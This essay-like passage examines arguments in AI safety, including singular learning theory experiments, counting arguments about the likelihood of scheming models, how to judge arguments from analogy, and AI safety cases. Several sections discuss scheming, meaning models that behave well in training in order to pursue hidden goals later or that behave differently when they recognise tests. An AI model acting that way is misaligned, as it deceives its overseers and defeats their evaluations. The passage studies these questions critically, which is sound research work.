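*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough to check whether a result about Bayesian learning carries over to gradient descent. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. The two weights for each input can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and in the main solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

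| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

These figures alone put the crossing at about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues also allowed for the prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller, and this moved their prediction to 601. When they sampled the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points, so the theory worked well for a Bayesian learner.

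Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 data points, a sample size at which the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. Training paused at the kinds of polygon the theory had identified, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in estimated complexity. But they never observed a move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest this move may be rare, and note that a barrier of high loss can separate two regions. They say there is "no *necessary* relation" between the posterior's transitions and those of SGD.

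They conjecture instead that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some number of data points. Their calculations support this for most of the jumps they saw and are inconclusive for two. Even if the conjecture is true, it only lets us infer jumps in the posterior from jumps in training. Predicting training from the posterior requires the converse, and the pentagon is a counterexample to that, at least within the length of these runs.

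### A transformer that changes its method

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied the theory to a transformer with 2.65 million weights. Transformers are the type of network used for language models. Each training sequence contains 16 examples of one hidden rule, which is one of M possible rules. Each rule multiplies eight numbers by eight fixed coefficients, then adds the results and some noise. The network has to work out the rule from the earlier examples.

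The network can use a general method that works for any rule, or a specialized method that works out which of the M rules applies. The specialized method is more accurate in training but fails on new rules. As M grows, it becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. The theory therefore gives different predictions for different values of M:

| Number of rules | Predicted course of training | Result |
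|---|---|---|
| Small | Straight to the specialized method | As predicted, with a slight detour at 6 and 8 rules |
| Intermediate | First the general method, then the specialized one | As predicted from 16 to 128 rules |
| Large | The general method until training ends | As predicted from 362 rules |

Other researchers had already noticed the detour through the general method, so part of this success was in explaining a known pattern. Estimating λ was the newer test. As expected, the specialized method's λ rose with M and overtook the general method's at about the point where the detour began. Above 32 rules, the specialized method's λ unexpectedly levelled off, possibly because the networks only partly implemented that method.

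The theory also implies that with enough data, a Bayesian learner will always abandon the general method, however many rules there are. The trained networks with 362 or more rules never abandoned it. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little training, too small a network and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. They couldn't determine from their follow-up analysis which explanation was right.

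Grokking is harder to explain. Some networks first memorize their training examples and much later switch to a simpler method that has the same training loss but generalizes. If two solutions have equal loss, the formula gives the simpler one a lower free energy at every n, so it can't explain why the network learned the complex one first. Carroll and colleagues say that the smaller terms might explain this order.

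### From the posterior to a misaligned model

*You Are What You Eat* uses the same formula to argue that the posterior can favour behaviour developers don't want, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Developers might specify the behaviour they want so well that it has the lowest possible loss. But human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that follows them may be complex, while a shortcut that handles most cases correctly could be much simpler. With limited data, the posterior would then favour the shortcut.

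The paper's conclusion about trained networks depends on SGD finding the weights that the posterior favours, and on additional training steps having the same effect as additional data. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and cites the transformer experiment in support, but none of the experiments establishes it. Watanabe's formula is about the number of data points, whereas the two experiments followed training over time. The pentagon shows that SGD can stay at a solution the posterior no longer favours, and the transformers with many rules may show the same thing.

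There is better support for a weaker claim, that training tends to find simple solutions before complex ones. Researchers found this order by analysing gradient descent itself in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study mathematically. Their result doesn't depend on the Bayesian posterior, but it also gives no formula for when a large network will switch from a simple solution to a more complex one.

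If the hypothesis were true, it could take an enormous amount of data for the intended behaviour to become more probable than the shortcut. Suppose the two differ on one training example in a million, where the shortcut's loss is 0.01 higher, so its average loss is higher by 0.00000001. If the shortcut's λ is lower by 1,000, the intended behaviour becomes more probable only after about 2.9 trillion data points. If the two never differ in training, the shortcut remains more probable however much data there is.

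However, a simple solution need not be a bad one. In the transformer experiment, only the simple method worked on new rules. The safety argument therefore also needs evidence that the simplest solutions to real training data are harmful. Extending the argument to reinforcement learning would take further work, because Watanabe's formula assumes independent data from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions affect the data it receives. *You Are What You Eat* lists this extension as an open challenge.

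### Counting schemers

A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own, unintended goals later. Its training loss can be as low as an honest model's because it gives the same answers. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the chance of scheming by counting the possibilities.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a strict version of this argument. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve it. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, in which there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason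 why training would avoid them. He concedes that this version is "not especially principled".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't learn to add. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. That leaves 99,999,008 other problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Nearly every function that fits the 992 training problems gets nearly all the others wrong, yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

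Networks generalize even though they could fit their training data with weights that fail on new data. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to fail on new images. The classifiers had nearly perfect training accuracy, did no better than chance on new images, and often had weights close to those that SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make everything 50 percent likely. They also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with anything. If goals are just a way of describing patterns of behaviour, it makes little sense to count them as though training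 picked one from a list.

They conclude that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less. This is much stronger than their main argument allows, because refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't make it improbable. They also give some positive reasons to think it improbable, but only briefly. One is that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly after a subtle cue.

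### What to count

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted weight settings instead of functions. Many more weight settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them should lead us to expect networks to generalize. The results of Mingard and colleagues support this for digits. The addition example refutes the argument that counts functions, but not the one that counts weight settings.

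Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

The commenters also disagreed about simplicity. One argued that "pursue whatever goal happens to be here" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", so a measure that favours short descriptions could favour schemers. The commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story. A measure that also penalizes running time would therefore disfavour schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

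| What gets equal weight | Implication for overfitting | Implication for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Each function that fits the training data | Almost all networks overfit, which is false | Unreliable, given that failure |
| Each possible goal | None | Schemers greatly outnumber honest models |
| Each setting of the weights | Networks usually generalize, as they do | Depends on how much of the weight space schemers occupy |
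| Each program of a fixed length, including unused space | Simple rules dominate | Schemers may dominate if their goals can be arbitrary |
| The same, with a penalty for running time | Simple, fast rules dominate | Less favourable to schemers |

Suppose there are 1,000 separate scheming solutions and one honest one, all with the same loss and the same prior terms. If each scheming solution has a λ 1 higher than the honest one's, Watanabe's formula gives posterior odds of scheming of 1,000/n, where n is the number of data points. Scheming is then ten times as probable as honesty after 100 data points, but a thousand times less probable after a million. If λ is 1 lower instead, the odds are 1,000n, and more data makes scheming more probable. As n grows, the complexity of the scheming solutions, which λ measures, soon matters much more than their number, and counting possible goals doesn't measure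 that complexity.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the dispute is about that condition. Whether there is a strong reason to expect honest models depends on the measure that training follows, much as the power-seeking theorems depend on giving reward functions equal weight.

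We can't settle this by extrapolating from the existing tests on digits. An honest model and a successful schemer would give the same answers on the training data and on ordinary test questions, so the method of Mingard and colleagues would count them as one function. The comparison with overfitting has a related weakness. Engineers can detect overfitting and have spent decades choosing designs and training methods that avoid it, but they can't select against scheming in the same way if the schemer passes their tests.

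## How to state the limits of an argument from analogy

In most of these disputes, critics had to work out for themselves which premises an argument needed. The philosopher Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, lists three questions to put to any argument from analogy, and writers on AI have already asked all of them about human evolution:

- Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity? Selection shapes a brain only through the genome, whereas gradient descent changes the network directly.
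- Is the conclusion right in the source? Cannell denies that humans have failed by evolution's standard.
- Does another case resemble the source but call for a different conclusion? Dog breeding is also selection, and it mostly produced the dispositions that breeders chose.

A good answer to the first question often narrows a conclusion without refuting it. Walton discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which a person wakes up to find that strangers have connected his kidneys to a dying violinist, who will need them for nine months. Thomson argues that he may disconnect himself, and that a pregnant woman may likewise end her pregnancy. Some critics reply that the person connected to the violinist did nothing to cause his situation, so the argument applies only if the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as in rape.

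Meinertsen, in *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy*, objects that Walton's approach depends on a controversial view of similarity, and proposes four core questions that don't. Walton's questions also leave open which differences matter and how strong the conclusion can be. A researcher who wants to state both could follow these steps:

1. State the source result with all its premises.
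2. Name the kind of link: instantiation, limit equivalence, structural analogy or figure of speech.
3. Mark each premise as met, failed or unknown in the target.
4. Pick out the premises that the proof or causal account actually uses.
5. Say whether the conclusion is "worth investigating" or "probable".
6. Name an observation of the target that would defeat the conclusion.

The fourth step prevents a long list of differences from looking like a refutation. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, but only the missing lid affects the proof. If a premise the proof uses fails for the target, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason. A premise doesn't count as met if we don't know whether it holds, because then knowing less about the target would make the argument stronger. Oliver Sourbut and Turner both followed much of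 this practice. Sourbut listed the assumptions behind a proof that selection and gradient descent agree, and Turner warned readers against applying his theorems about optimal policies to trained systems.

### Rewriting an overstated sentence

The sentence "Selection and gradient descent are equivalent, so trained systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend" relies on two results but leaves one out. The first is the proof that selection, in the limit of tiny mutations, moves a genome on average in the direction of gradient descent. Because the proof is not about goals, the conclusion also depends on the history of human desires, which the sentence omits.

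An equivalence has two sides, so the premises need checking in human evolution as well as in training:

| Premise | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a fixed function | Failed, because rivals and surroundings changed | Met with a fixed dataset, failed if developers change the reward |
| Steps are extremely small | Met only roughly | Met only roughly |
| Variation favours no direction | Failed | Not needed, because training computes the gradient |
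| Different goals can earn the same score | Met | Met in the coin game, very likely met in large models |
| The process settles on a goal other than the intended one, or other than the score | Met | Met in some experiments, otherwise unknown |
| The average direction of the steps determines which goal emerges | Unknown | Unknown, and doubtful |

The proof uses the first three premises, two of which fail for human evolution. These failures do little harm to the claim about goals, which depends on the fourth and fifth premises. The proof would support that claim only if the last premise held, which is doubtful given how differently evolution strategies and reinforcement learning behaved on the same reward. The word "equivalent" therefore only makes the argument sound more rigorous. That leaves a structural analogy and some direct evidence from small networks and language models.

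At the strength these premises allow, the sentence becomes:

Natural selection and training both favour whatever scores well, and a score can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Human desires no longer track reproduction, and some trained networks have pursued goals their designers did not intend, so it is worth testing whether larger systems trained in similar ways also pursue unintended goals.

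A writer could make a stronger claim about a narrower set of systems. For small agents like those in the coin game, a writer can reasonably call an unintended goal "probable" if training never separates the intended goal from an easier one, because researchers have repeatedly seen such agents learn the easier one. The claim has to include that condition, since moving the coin in a few training levels made the unintended goal much rarer.

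Good behaviour would count against the rewritten sentence if it occurred in situations where the intended goal and its likely alternatives call for different actions. If a system chose the unintended action in 1 percent of such situations, 300 independent tests would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once. A clean record over 300 tests would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent in such situations. It would be weak evidence about other situations, or about a system that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

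### "Not analogical but structural"

In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) applies lessons from student dropout to AI regulation and says that "the transfer is not analogical but structural". The lessons come from CAPIRE, a framework Paz built to study engineering programmes at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. The longest chain of prerequisites there has fourteen courses and takes at least seven semesters, so a student who fails an early course can fall far behind. In simulations, higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules helped much more if the university also redesigned the curriculum, for instance by shortening these chains. Paz infers that AI regulators should not only sort systems into risk classes but also map how systems and firms depend on one another, and simulate how firms will react to a rule before adopting it.

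Paz supports the transfer with a table of five properties that education and AI share: non-linearity, emergence, feedback loops, strategic adaptation and path dependence. The table describes each property briefly but doesn't measure it. The entry for non-linearity, for example, is that small changes to a curriculum have large effects while universities absorb large reforms, and that minor AI rules cause major restructuring while firms neutralize extensive ones. Almost any outcome would fit this entry. Fisheries and housing markets would probably fit all five, but nobody would expect the lesson about prerequisites to apply to fisheries.

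The table shows that the two systems resemble each other at a very general level, so the transfer is a fairly loose structural analogy. It would become an instantiation if Paz stated a result whose premises both systems meet. He comes close when he recommends against using information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. Early versions of CAPIRE predicted dropout impressively because they made this mistake. It spoils any forecast, so regulators can adopt the rule without comparing themselves to universities.

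The advice about simulation relies on the comparison between students and AI firms, because it depends on how firms behave. Paz acknowledges that firms, unlike students, have the money and motive to influence the rules as well as adapt to them. Paz also notes that the findings come from a single university, that the AI framework is still a proposal, and that having developed both frameworks creates a risk of bias.

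Applying the result to AI regulation requires measurements from AI regulation. In one of Paz's scenarios, firms split their systems into components so that no component crosses the threshold for strict rules. Researchers could count the systems just above and just below such a threshold, before and after a rule takes effect. They could then check whether a simulation of the kind Paz recommends predicted the change better than a simple estimate based on compliance costs. If it did, that would support the advice about simulation, but it wouldn't establish that the other properties match.

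### Shared premises, convenient sources and old evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common guideline is that several analogies for the same conclusion make an argument stronger, but this holds only to the extent that they can fail separately. For example, three warnings about AI are based on an employee who neglects whatever her bonus doesn't cover, an optimal policy that avoids shutdown, and an agent that maximizes a badly chosen objective. When people apply these to a trained network and its training reward, all three depend on the premise that the network competently pursues that reward. If that premise has an even chance of being true and the arguments have no other weakness, the chance that at least one of them is sound is 50 percent. It would be 87.5 percent if each depended on an independent premise with an even chance. The agent that ran past the coin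 is evidence against the shared premise, so it weakens all three warnings.

The analogy to human evolution suggests that a trained system may *not* pursue its reward, so a writer can't simply add it as a fourth warning. A writer can still use it to argue that a system is dangerous whether or not it pursues its reward, but that is one argument with two cases, and the writer has to defend both.

Another fault is to choose an analogy to support a conclusion already reached. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of metaphors in AI policy for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies and what each emphasizes to policymakers. Describing AI as an evolutionary process draws attention to unpredictable results and reward hacking, while describing it as a tool suggests that ordinary questions of engineering and reliability are enough. In a copyright dispute over image generators, the plaintiffs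 called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of the training images, while others compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which would imply that copyright law permits the training or doesn't cover it.

The choice of metaphor can affect what people support. The survey cites a 2011 study in which most participants favoured law-and-order policies whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to policies modelled on public health. To avoid choosing a source because it suits their conclusion, writers can state what a good source must share with the target before they consider what each source implies, and then report the best one that supports the opposite conclusion.

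People also keep using an analogy after they have direct evidence. The encyclopedia warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when researchers collect data that fit it. Maas's survey gives an example from debates about publishing AI research. In computer security, revealing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can fix it. Some people apply this rule to AI systems that could be misused, but society may have no quick fix for the weaknesses those systems exploit. Evidence about particular releases would be a better guide than the old rule.

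The argument from human evolution is in a similar position, now that experiments have produced unintended goals in networks. These experiments don't cover future systems, but extrapolating from today's networks at least keeps the training method roughly the same, if future developers still use it. When evolution and today's networks lead to different predictions about a future network, today's networks are usually the better guide.

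### Doubts in a safety case

Engineers have long had to state how an argument about safety could fail. Six UK industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI. A developer might argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the system reliably behaves well, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe.

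Such a safety case can omit an important danger without the reviewers noticing. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", and that regulators withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the original argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a systematic search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons a safety argument might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that people outside the company take part in this search. It also warns that confidence in a safety case is very difficult to quantify credibly.

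Analogies are a good way to find defeaters. Suppose a developer argues that a model is trustworthy because it behaved well in thousands of tests. A critic who knows about the coin game can ask whether any of those tests distinguished the intended goal from other goals that fit the training. The doubt is reasonable even if the critic has no idea how likely a bad goal is, and the developer can respond by running the missing tests. "Evolution shows that AI will turn on us" is much less useful as a defeater, because the developer can't tell from it which test could resolve the doubt.

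In a safety case, a developer needs an analogy to support a stronger conclusion than a critic does. A developer who cites the domestication of dogs as a reason to think a model is safe has to show that safety is highly probable, whereas a critic only has to show that a possible problem is worth investigating.

### Warnings about systems that nobody can test

These standards may seem to rule out warnings when people most need them. Researchers can't check many of the premises about a system until it exists, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. A developer could also demand strict proof from critics while offering none that the system will be safe.

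The usual reply is that a danger doesn't have to be probable to justify a precaution. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, distinguish arguments about what to believe from deliberation about what to do. Someone arguing about what to believe has a burden of proof from the start, but nobody does in deliberation, where the participants look for the best available action. An analogy too weak to settle a belief may therefore still matter to a decision. But they also warn that an analogy its author meant only to support a belief can persuade people to act for the wrong reasons.

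How much a weak argument can justify depends on the precaution. On a simple calculation, a precaution is worth its cost if

probability of harm × share of the harm it prevents × size of the harm > cost

Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion, and either a test or a delay would prevent half of the loss. A $1 million test is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 0.02 percent, but a $1 billion delay is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20 percent. An analogy that makes a danger worth investigating will often be enough to justify the test, but justifying the delay requires evidence about how probable the failure is.

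This reply works less well for the largest harms. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability can justify enormous sacrifices, and the decision then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate reliably. Weak analogies may also suggest that a precaution is itself gravely dangerous, for instance because a delay lets a less careful developer take the lead. High stakes are a reason to take both dangers seriously, but they don't show which precaution to choose.

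Clymer and colleagues offer a partial solution by requiring the developer to justify deployment. They recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, with 0.1 percent as an example threshold for catastrophe. The developer then has to show that the probability of catastrophe is below the threshold, so a critic doesn't have to show that catastrophe is probable. This answers the complaint about the burden of proof, but it gives vague doubts more weight, because a developer can't rule out a danger that nobody has described. A critic who names the premise in doubt and the observation that would settle it gives the developer a fair chance to respond.

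A warning about systems that don't exist yet can include a sign to look for in weaker systems and a precaution to take if it appears. Strict standards seem compatible with such early warnings, and with cheap or reversible precautions. Their drawback is that officials may hear "worth investigating" as "there is no evidence", and some true warnings will get less attention than they deserve. Overstating the evidence is also risky. Maas warns in a survey that careless analogies can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws, especially once they become entrenched. Paz recommends that AI regulations include automatic reviews and expiry dates. These would suit a rule that legislators base on an analogy, because they could change it once someone tests the system it was about.
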